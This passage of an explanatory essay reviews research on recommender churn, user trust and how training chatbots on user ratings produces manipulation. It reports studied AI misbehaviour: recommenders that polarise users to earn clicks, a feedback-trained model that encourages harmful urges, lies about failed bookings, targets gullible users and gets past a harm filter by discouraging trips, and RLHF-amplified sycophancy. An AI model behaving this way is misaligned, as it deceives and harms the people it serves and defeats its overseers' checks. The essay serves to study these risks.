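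The best policy resembles a binary search, going up after a success and down after a warning, but it stops before it finds the user's exact tolerance. With $p$ at 0.5 and the other numbers as before, a user with a tolerance of 0.9 never receives anything close to 0.9, because at some point a slightly better estimate isn't worth the risk. The policy stops early even if nobody ever leaves, because the platform still loses one reward each time it oversteps. If users nearly always stay after an overstep, the platform should open above 0.5, which is more likely to exceed their tolerance. If they seldom stay, and the platform puts enough weight on the future, it should open below 0.5.

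Rangi and colleagues give each user a patience budget instead. Each time the platform oversteps, the user loses one unit of patience, and leaves when none is left. The platform knows how much patience users start with but can't observe how much anyone has left. It uses up some of that patience to learn what each user will tolerate. If a user accepts 0.3 and objects to 0.6, the tolerance must lie between the two, and the platform keeps narrowing the range until it is small enough, then settles at the lower end. The number of contacts before a user gets personal treatment grows with the size of the budget and doesn't depend on how many users the platform has.

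Later bandits also take account of how the last item went. Yang, Liu and Ying (2022), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment*, model a video app in which a user may close the app after each item, and is more likely to do so after a run of bad ones. Their algorithm, ULCB, gives each type of video $a$ a score and shows the type with the highest:

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{\mu}(a) \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log t + 4\log(\log t)}{2N(a)}}$$

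Here $\bar{\mu}(a)$ is the share of showings that users liked, $N(a)$ is the number of showings, and $t$ counts all showings of any type. The square root is large for types that the app has rarely shown. The algorithm adds the square root after a video the user liked, which favours unfamiliar types, and subtracts it after one the user disliked, which favours types already known to be liked.

This makes sense if, for example, users leave only after two disliked videos in a row and like the best type 90% of the time. A poor choice right after a disliked video then loses ten times as many future likes as the same choice right after a liked one. ULCB's guarantee requires that mistakes do more harm after a disappointment, which won't be true of every audience. Users who leave also come back for another visit in this model, so the algorithm serves to make visits longer, which it does by experimenting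 most on people who are enjoying themselves.

*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) covers a recommender that must work out which type of user it is serving before the user leaves. There too, the best policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations. A weakness of all these models is that the system's actions never change what the user likes or tolerates, so none of them fits a user whose tolerance drops a little with every irritating message. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (2025) leaves the case of preferences that depend on earlier recommendations to future work.

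### Thirty-five million radio listeners

The best measurements of real departures suggest that people leave gradually. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an internet radio service, over 21 months from June 2014. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, got three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 advertisements per break. Another 10% kept the usual schedule. Because some breaks went unsold and the experiment covered only the mobile app, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour.

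Each extra advertisement per hour reduced total listening by about 2.1% and the chance that a person was still listening in the final month by about 0.9%. On those figures, roughly 9,000 fewer people listened in the final month under the heaviest schedule than would have under the usual one. Some listeners switched to paid subscriptions without advertisements, which increased as advertising did.

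The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off. A test that stopped after a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment on more than seven million users, in which the effect on listening again took over a year to stabilise. A model in which people have a fixed tolerance and leave the first time it is exceeded seems to describe these listeners poorly. Goli and colleagues suggest that people take time to notice a modest change in advertising and to change their listening habits.

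### Learning to ignore advertisements

People can also stay but stop paying attention. Google found that its search users gradually become more or less likely to click on ads, depending on what earlier ads were like. The company calls a decline *ads blindness* and an increase *ads sightedness*.

This learning is hard to separate from the immediate effect of a change. If a group sees more advertisements and clicks on a smaller share of them, the extra ones may just be worse. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is to show two groups different advertisements for several months and then show both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups learned earlier, but this method gives no result until the treatment ends. The other solution adds a group of users, drawn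 afresh each day, who see the new advertisements for that day only and still have the habits of people used to the old ones. Comparing them with users who have had the new advertisements all along measures the learning while the treatment is still running.

After each of ten changes to Google's advertising system, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at a similar rate each time. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the cause was the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked, meaning both their relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and for the business.

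Ads blindness is less like a fatal state than a departure is, because the company still sees these users every day and their willingness to click can rise as well as fall. But detecting the change took studies lasting about three months each, and these measured it only as an average over many users. Google therefore could not have known when one more bad advertisement would be too many for a particular person.

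### Whether trust comes back

Some experiments track people's trust in automated advice through a run of errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed participants 60 questions, each with a simulated question-answering system's answer and stated confidence. For each question, participants decided whether the system's answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned whether it was. The questions had invented premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

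In the main experiment, one group saw a system whose confidence was a fair guide throughout. Another saw 10 such questions, then 5 on which the system was highly confident and wrong, then 45 normal ones. The second group bet about 5 cents on average and the first about 7. Answers that were correct but given with low confidence did less damage. A further experiment varied the number of confident errors:

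| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgments, after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The drop after a single error could be chance, but three errors had a clear effect. By the end, participants who saw five errors could tell when the system was right almost as well as people who had never seen it fail, yet they still bet less on it. The experiment covered only dozens of questions and took less than seven minutes on average, so it is weak evidence of how people feel a month later. By contrast, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust fell right after advice that had made a person's answer worse, but rose over time as people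 saw that the system was usually accurate.

A company might try to repair lost trust. Most of the evidence on such repairs comes from studies of people working with robots. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review that found mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) summarises research in which an explanation combined with an apology was among the more effective repairs. When a robot kept making mistakes, none of the four repairs fully restored trust, although the next mistake may have come too soon for them to work.

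An apology is probably the closest thing the reminders app has to a backup policy. Studies cited in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) found that verbal repairs become less effective as violations add up, and that a promise the robot then breaks reduces trust more than a simpler repair would have. So, unlike cutting a turbine's fuel, apologizing becomes a less useful way to make experiments safe the more the app experiments.

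### Who is left in the data

Departures are easy to count but unreliable as a warning sign, partly because people who leave no longer appear in the data. In Johari and Schmit's example, everyone with a tolerance below 0.5 leaves after the first contact. This raises the average tolerance among users from 0.5 to 0.75, and nobody leaves again. An analyst who looks only at current users will see perfect retention and may conclude that people are happy with the messages. Goli and colleagues raise the same concern about Pandora, where the listeners most sensitive to advertising may have left early, leaving an audience that seems more tolerant than the original one.

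The other problem is that people leave only if they know they have a reason to. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser, a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was right on the first four questions for some students and wrong on all four for others. In their third experiment, the fifth question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

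When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser with the good record talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, and the one with the bad record only 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the good adviser and 48% for the bad one, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, the last question was one the students were unsure about. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%, even though the students rated the bad adviser as wrong more often.

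Trust in these experiments started high and fell only when people saw evidence that it was misplaced. Most products offer much less evidence than a quiz that marks every answer. Somebody who takes poor financial or dietary advice may not find out for years, and even then may not blame the adviser. Until then they look just like a satisfied user, as does somebody who keeps returning to a chatbot because they have become dependent on it. A penalty of 5 for each lost user would not help either of them. It would make them more valuable to the platform, which could avoid the penalty by any means that kept them from leaving.

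## How trial and error arrives at manipulation

The reminders app can earn more reward by becoming more useful or by making people anxious about missing a day. Anxiety is easier to produce because the learning system controls only the messages. It can't add a feature or fix a bug, but it can use the messages to change how people feel.

A learning system can arrive at manipulation without anyone intending it. Suppose a language model writes an app's reminders, so the wording varies by chance, and a few messages happen to hint that the user's friends have noticed their absence. People who get these messages open the app slightly more often, so the next round of training makes such hints more common. Some of the new hints are more pointed, and the most pointed ones bring the most people back. After enough rounds, the app is sending messages that make users feel guilty for staying away.

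*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes another incentive for recommenders to change people, which is that clicks are easier to predict when users are more predictable. When a system keeps retraining on its own results, it is hard to tell whether it has learned what people like, whether they have changed on their own, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that score well. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers write the simulated users and can see exactly when they change.

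### A recommender that polarises people first

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that recommend news and social media posts. They say *user tampering* is possible when such a system can raise its long-term reward by changing the user's opinions. To decide whether a particular system does this, they imagine retraining it in a world where recommendations don't affect what people want. If it would have learned to recommend different things there, it is exploiting user tampering.

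In their simulation, each user gets 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The simulation represents each user with three numbers, the chances of clicking on an article from each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for the others. Every click earns the system a reward of 1. Users change only when someone with a political leaning gets an article from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum chance of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which seeing a lot of opposing content on social media often made people more polarised.

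If the system shows the strong-left user only left-wing articles, it gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by a fifth. Four right-wing articles then bring that chance up to its maximum of 0.75 and get about 0.4 clicks themselves. The remaining 26 articles, all left-wing, get 19.5 clicks, which brings the total to about 20 instead of 12.

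The system used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation. Nothing in the method refers to opinions, but the system still found the strategy for all four users who had a political leaning. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, even though these users seldom clicked on them. After that, the user was further to the left, and the system showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no way to polarise the centrist, whose recommendations followed their existing tastes. The same phases appeared with users who were not in its training, and repeated retraining produced much the same policy.

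Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude rule that picked articles at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with the most successful source. It earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that the system could have done about as well without tampering. This seems to underrate the crude rule's own effect on people. Ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, so the rule accidentally polarised people too.

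The more serious limitation is that the researchers built in the polarising effect themselves. Their result shows that a learning system will find such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people or whether using it would be worthwhile.

In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built a more detailed simulation and got a different result. Its users hold beliefs on a scale from far left to far right, see content from seven political categories, and can leave if they get bored. Content that opposes their beliefs still pushes them towards the extremes. Sparr rewarded one agent for any click, a second only for clicks on extreme content, and a third only for clicks on moderate content. The table compares these agents with random choice and a simple handwritten rule on 1,000 simulated users.

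| Agent | Recommendations clicked | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 100% |
| Handwritten rule | 61% | 20% |
| Reward for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Reward for extreme content only | 59% | 18% |
| Reward for moderate content only | 51% | 23% |

The agent that earned reward from any click did not drive people to the extremes. On average it showed no extreme content, and its users ended up in two fairly moderate clusters. This seems to be because the chance that Sparr's simulated users click depends only on how close an article is to their current view, so someone at the far left clicks no more often than someone in the middle. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users, by contrast, click more once they are polarised. Whether a system learns to polarise people therefore depends on whether polarised people click more, which neither simulation can settle. It is still worrying that the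 agent built to polarise people lost only one percentage point of clicks, because a small change in how users behave could make polarising them the better way to get clicks.

### Four ways to earn a thumbs-up

A chatbot has far more ways to influence someone than a recommender does, because it writes its own messages instead of only choosing among articles that other people wrote. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. The study started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training, and put it in four settings with simulated users.

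| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful urge and wants support for it | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | The booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim success, cast doubt on the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on an action | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
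| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training was a loop:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Another language model had written about 128,000 opening situations, so the model never saw the same one twice.
2. A language model takes the user's perspective and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are discarded.
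4. A training method called KTO makes replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely.
5. The updated model goes back to step 1, until the ratings stop rising.

KTO learns from separate good and bad examples. That suits products in which people rate one reply at a time and never compare two.

The loop has no special method for exploration, so the model tried new things only because language models choose their words partly at random. At the start it behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some cases in the advice setting, and its safety training often steered it directly away from the replies that would have earned the best ratings. Williams and colleagues were surprised that harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

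Trial and error can arrive at manipulation without a big change in any single round, which makes the result less surprising. Suppose 5% of a model's replies happen to leave out a health warning, and those replies earn the best ratings. The thumbs-up examples are the top 6.25% of all replies, so four-fifths of them leave out the warning. The next version of the model will leave it out more often, and some of its replies will also say something encouraging.

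By the end of training, the model's behavior had changed greatly. One invented user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them. The model praised the plan and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

The result held across three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. Another training method, which used only the best conversations, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no more harm than training on one or two turns, which Williams and colleagues attributed to weak methods.

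### Two users in a hundred

In those experiments, every user rewarded the harmful behaviour. That is plausible for the booking setting, where nobody can see the error, but much less so for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. So Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into *gameable* ones, who give good ratings to harmful encouragement, and others who don't. The model also saw background notes on each user, with traits that suggested either gullibility or independence.

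Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the other 98% appropriate advice. To see why, let $q$ be the probability that a particular user is gameable. Let $G$ be the rating the model gains by encouraging a gameable user, and $L$ the rating it loses by encouraging anybody else. Encouragement then raises the expected rating when

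$$qG > (1-q)L$$

If $G$ and $L$ are equal, this requires $q$ to be above one half. If a model's only information is that 2% of users are gameable, it gets the highest reward by treating everybody well. Once the notes distinguish users from one another, $q$ is close to 1 for a few people and close to 0 for the rest, and the highest reward comes from harming only those few. The same information that lets a chatbot personalise its help also makes this targeting possible.

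In further experiments, half the users were gameable, and the model needed little information to target them. In one, the users differed only in their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes hinted at gullibility, perhaps because a description of a gullible person makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another, all users opened with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them by their next reply. It made mistakes, but 75% of its conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

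Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. They tested it on two versions of an invented user who differed only in character traits. In both, he was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to use it again to get through his shifts. The model told the version who depended on the chatbot's guidance that he needed a small dose. It congratulated the other on staying clean and challenged his belief that he needed the drug.

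In most such cases, the model justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good. It had never used written reasoning during training, so training had not directly rewarded these justifications. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning but don't claim it shows an intention to manipulate, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. Training selects such replies in the same way with or without that intention.

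### What happened when they tried to stop it

The first remedy was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. Williams and colleagues used examples of good and bad answers from two public collections for up to 75% of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm. This may be because the safety examples rarely resemble the situations in which harmful replies earn high ratings, so a model can learn to behave well in general but badly in those situations.

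The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried versions of the filter that used a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale, and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had access to the error, and its instructions explained that hiding an error from the user was deception. But steering somebody away from a trip looks much like ordinary advice, so the filter let these conversations through, and they were now among the best-rated ones left.

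The filter failed differently in the therapy and political settings. It removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that passed. Even an acceptable reply can make the next version of the model worse. The top sixteenth always contains the most flattering replies that pass the filter, and training on these makes the model more flattering in general.

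Standard tests also often missed the harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues tested the trained models with two measures of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests, and one of toxic language. Scores often did not change, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained models scored no differently from the original model. Models given extra safety training scored better, but in the therapy setting they were about as harmful as before.

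The bad behaviour spread to some situations outside training. A model trained only in the advice setting, for example, consistently lied about bookings. The general tests seem to have missed the behaviour because their questions covered the wrong things, not because it was too narrow. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes a more direct approach, in which people in the US, the UK and India talk to a model about public policy, finance or health. The researchers record both the manipulative techniques the model uses and any changes in what people believe and do.

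### The formula for amplification

Williams and colleagues showed that training on feedback can produce manipulation, but not when to expect it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the mathematics for one kind of bad behaviour, agreeing with a user's false belief. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot learns to score well with a reward model trained on people's choices between replies, as Meta's AI characters did.

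Let $A$ be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let $r$ be the reply's reward, and let β measure how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Idealised training multiplies the probability of every possible reply by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The share of replies that endorse the false belief changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[A]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{before}}\left(A,\ e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

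The denominator is always positive, so the covariance decides the direction. Agreement becomes more common if, among the replies the model already gives, the agreeing ones tend to have larger values of $e^{\beta r}$. For a gentle push, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{change}\approx\beta\,p(1-p)\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}}-\bar r_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the original share of agreeing replies and the bracket contains the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting.

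The factor $p(1-p)$ reflects chance variation in the model's replies. If the model never agrees with the false belief, $p$ is zero, and training has nothing to amplify. If it agrees occasionally and agreement gets a higher reward, the share of agreeing replies grows. Suppose the reward for every agreeing reply is 0.5 higher than for every correcting one, and β is 2. The exact formula then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5 \times 2}$, or about 2.7, so a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time.

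A loop like the one Williams and colleagues used can apply this push repeatedly. If each round multiplies the odds by 2.7, a behaviour that starts in one reply in a thousand reaches about 13% of replies after five rounds and about 75% after eight. Real training is messier, but this example shows why rare behaviour can't safely be ignored when a product keeps retraining on its users' responses.

The reward gap comes only from people's comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the reward model can represent people's choices exactly, the gap depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins, not on which reply usually wins. Suppose the agreeing reply wins 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is outrageous. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.20 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.28, so the reward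 favours correction on average even though raters mildly prefer agreement in most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap favours agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies increased, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

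The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that a penalty of the right size stops training from increasing agreement while changing the model as little as possible. But this requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Training against an imperfect detector would favour replies whose agreement it misses, which is how the booking model got past its filter.

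### Would real people reward it?

One objection to Williams and colleagues is that they designed their users to be exploitable and then found that training exploited them. They concede part of this. Their booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting the simulated users who take the harmful action enjoy it and so give higher ratings later. The feedback is also much cleaner than real feedback. Every simulated conversation gets a precise score, whereas Meta's users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. If 2% of users were open to manipulation and gave hearts at the same rate as everyone else, a million messages would include about 20 hearts from them. It isn't clear that training would pick up such a faint pattern, although a large company collects far more than a million messages.

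The main reply is that the argument needs only a small minority of people who reward the wrong thing, and the 2% result was meant to show this. A second reply cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. Products already in use show milder forms of the same process. Meta's chatbot, for example, learned to say "bye" because doing so earned hearts.

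*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how often real people reward replies that are bad for them. It looked at three collections of human choices between chatbot replies and separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't, which earlier work had often failed to do. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

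| Collection | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak and often appears where agreement is deserved, which is evidence against the idea that people generally reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, shows a strong preference for agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that bias would be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button. The Arena result fits this conjecture, though Arena differs from the other collections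 in many other ways.

Labs now also use AI judges, with written criteria, in place of some human ratings. This changes the source of the exploitable preference but may not remove it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. They chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and some did. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is wrong. The researchers trained a small model on each set of criteria, and another on criteria that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap had grown from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3 points, which is still small, and 20 values picked at random gave gaps in both directions.

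The same researchers found larger differences in how finished models treat different people. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of someone else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want to be contradicted, compared with 14% from users most open to disagreement. These users were synthetic too, and the experiment doesn't show what caused the differences. But the models were already using cues about the person to adjust how much they agreed, which is the ability that targeting requires.

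The closest evidence from real use comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, take over their moral judgments, or make personal decisions for them. Severe risks were rare. The most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average.

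Thumbs-up rates were lower for some kinds of harm when people had already acted on Claude's replies. For example, some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the words didn't sound like their own. This suggests that ratings are misleading partly because people give them before they see the consequences, as when someone rates a well-written breakup message before sending it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes scored the riskier reply higher and did not reliably discourage these harms.

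The same pattern appears outside chatbot conversations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% rise in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were told to stay truthful.

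Real people do sometimes reward replies that are bad for them, and in simulations, models trained on such rewards learn to manipulate. No published experiment seems to have trained a model on real users' feedback and measured the resulting harm. Williams and colleagues decided against doing so because of the cost and the ethical problems. Companies that already retrain their models on users' responses could look for such harm without exposing anyone to a new experiment, but they would have to measure more than engagement.

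## Lasting harm to users, and how much of it can be undone

If the reminders app makes someone feel guilty, they can turn off notifications and will probably feel better within days. Someone who ended a marriage on a chatbot's advice may be unable to repair it. Trial and error works only if the learner can recover from its errors, and here the user has to do much of the recovering. The table lists the harms that researchers and plaintiffs have linked to chatbots, from least to most reversible.

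| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Death | No | Allegations in lawsuits |
| Self-harm | Only partly | Allegations in lawsuits |
| Broken relationships | Sometimes, if the other person is willing | Users' own remarks to a chatbot |
| Lost money | Yes, if somebody repays it | Users' own remarks to a chatbot |
| Fixed false beliefs | Yes, but the believer sees no need to | Users' own remarks, and allegations in lawsuits |
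| Dependence | Unknown | Randomised trials of about a month |
| Loneliness | At least partly | Randomised trials |

The evidence is better for milder harms. Researchers can't randomly assign people to something that might kill them, so experiments cover only harms that seem likely to wear off. Evidence about the worst outcomes comes from court papers and chat logs.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

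In the newest experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for conversations on other devices. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, not companionship.

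Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group than in the one-day group. This small effect would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The fourteen-day group also met people in person more often and felt better supported, and its lead in daily social contacts grew over the two weeks. Time spent working, mood and general wellbeing did not change.

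Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, 442 participants answered another survey. The fourteen-day group was still less lonely, now by 0.16 standard deviations.

The most likely explanation is that people turned to each other for help they would otherwise have got from AI, which gave them more reasons to be in contact. When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned seeking this kind of help, such as asking relatives for recipes. Another 42% reported little or no change. Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer, but the time they normally spent with AI each day made no difference.

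Participants in the experiment knew how long they had to abstain, which may have affected their answers. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 86% of the fourteen-day group, but adjusting for this gave similar results. About one in five of those who finished the fourteen days had broken the rules, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

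The follow-up also doesn't clearly show what happens when people go back to AI. The fourteen-day group said they were still using it less, though the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. They may have stayed less lonely because they kept some of their new habits. Either way, part of their loneliness was reversible. The experiment can't show whether two weeks removed all the loneliness that earlier AI use had added, because nobody measured how lonely these people were before they first opened an account.

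### A month of daily conversations

Other trials do the opposite and give people a chatbot to talk to. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

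People who talked to the chatbot longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so this is only a correlation. A bad month could make someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to the chatbot. Overall, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Since no group went without a chatbot, the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues point out.

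The differences between the assigned conditions were small and mixed. Personal topics left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but less emotionally dependent. For the same amount of use, people who had a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who had text. This comparison slightly favors voice, because the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer (about 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and the advantages faded with heavy use.

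Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They used a *steering vector*, which is a fixed pattern of numbers. Adding it to the model's internal activity while the model wrote made the model warmer and more inclined to talk about itself, and subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each of 2,028 British adults had a short conversation with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

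At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. But people's attachment grew. Kirk and colleagues asked them each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month, more steeply with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, while the warmest one put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was more than halfway from neutral to that moderate setting.

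Research on addiction distinguishes liking something from wanting it. Kirk and colleagues found that liking fell while wanting rose in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, it was one more for every 11. The pattern comes from four weeks of survey answers and is not a diagnosis of dependence. The trial followed people's attachment only until the end of the month, so it doesn't show how quickly the attachment fades once the conversations stop.

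The warm versions had no detectable effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, or on one of loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with another 1,506 people who had only one conversation all month, those who discussed personal matters were no worse off, and those who discussed politics were better off. This suggests that the people who discussed personal matters missed a benefit more than they were harmed, although the researchers did not randomise people between the one-conversation and month-long studies.

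Flattery may also subtly change how people see their friends. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) compared a chatbot that agreed with people about their personal dilemmas with a neutral one. Users of the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They spent as much time with other people as before, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and this comparison seems to have made ordinary conversation less satisfying.

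### Trials in which companions helped

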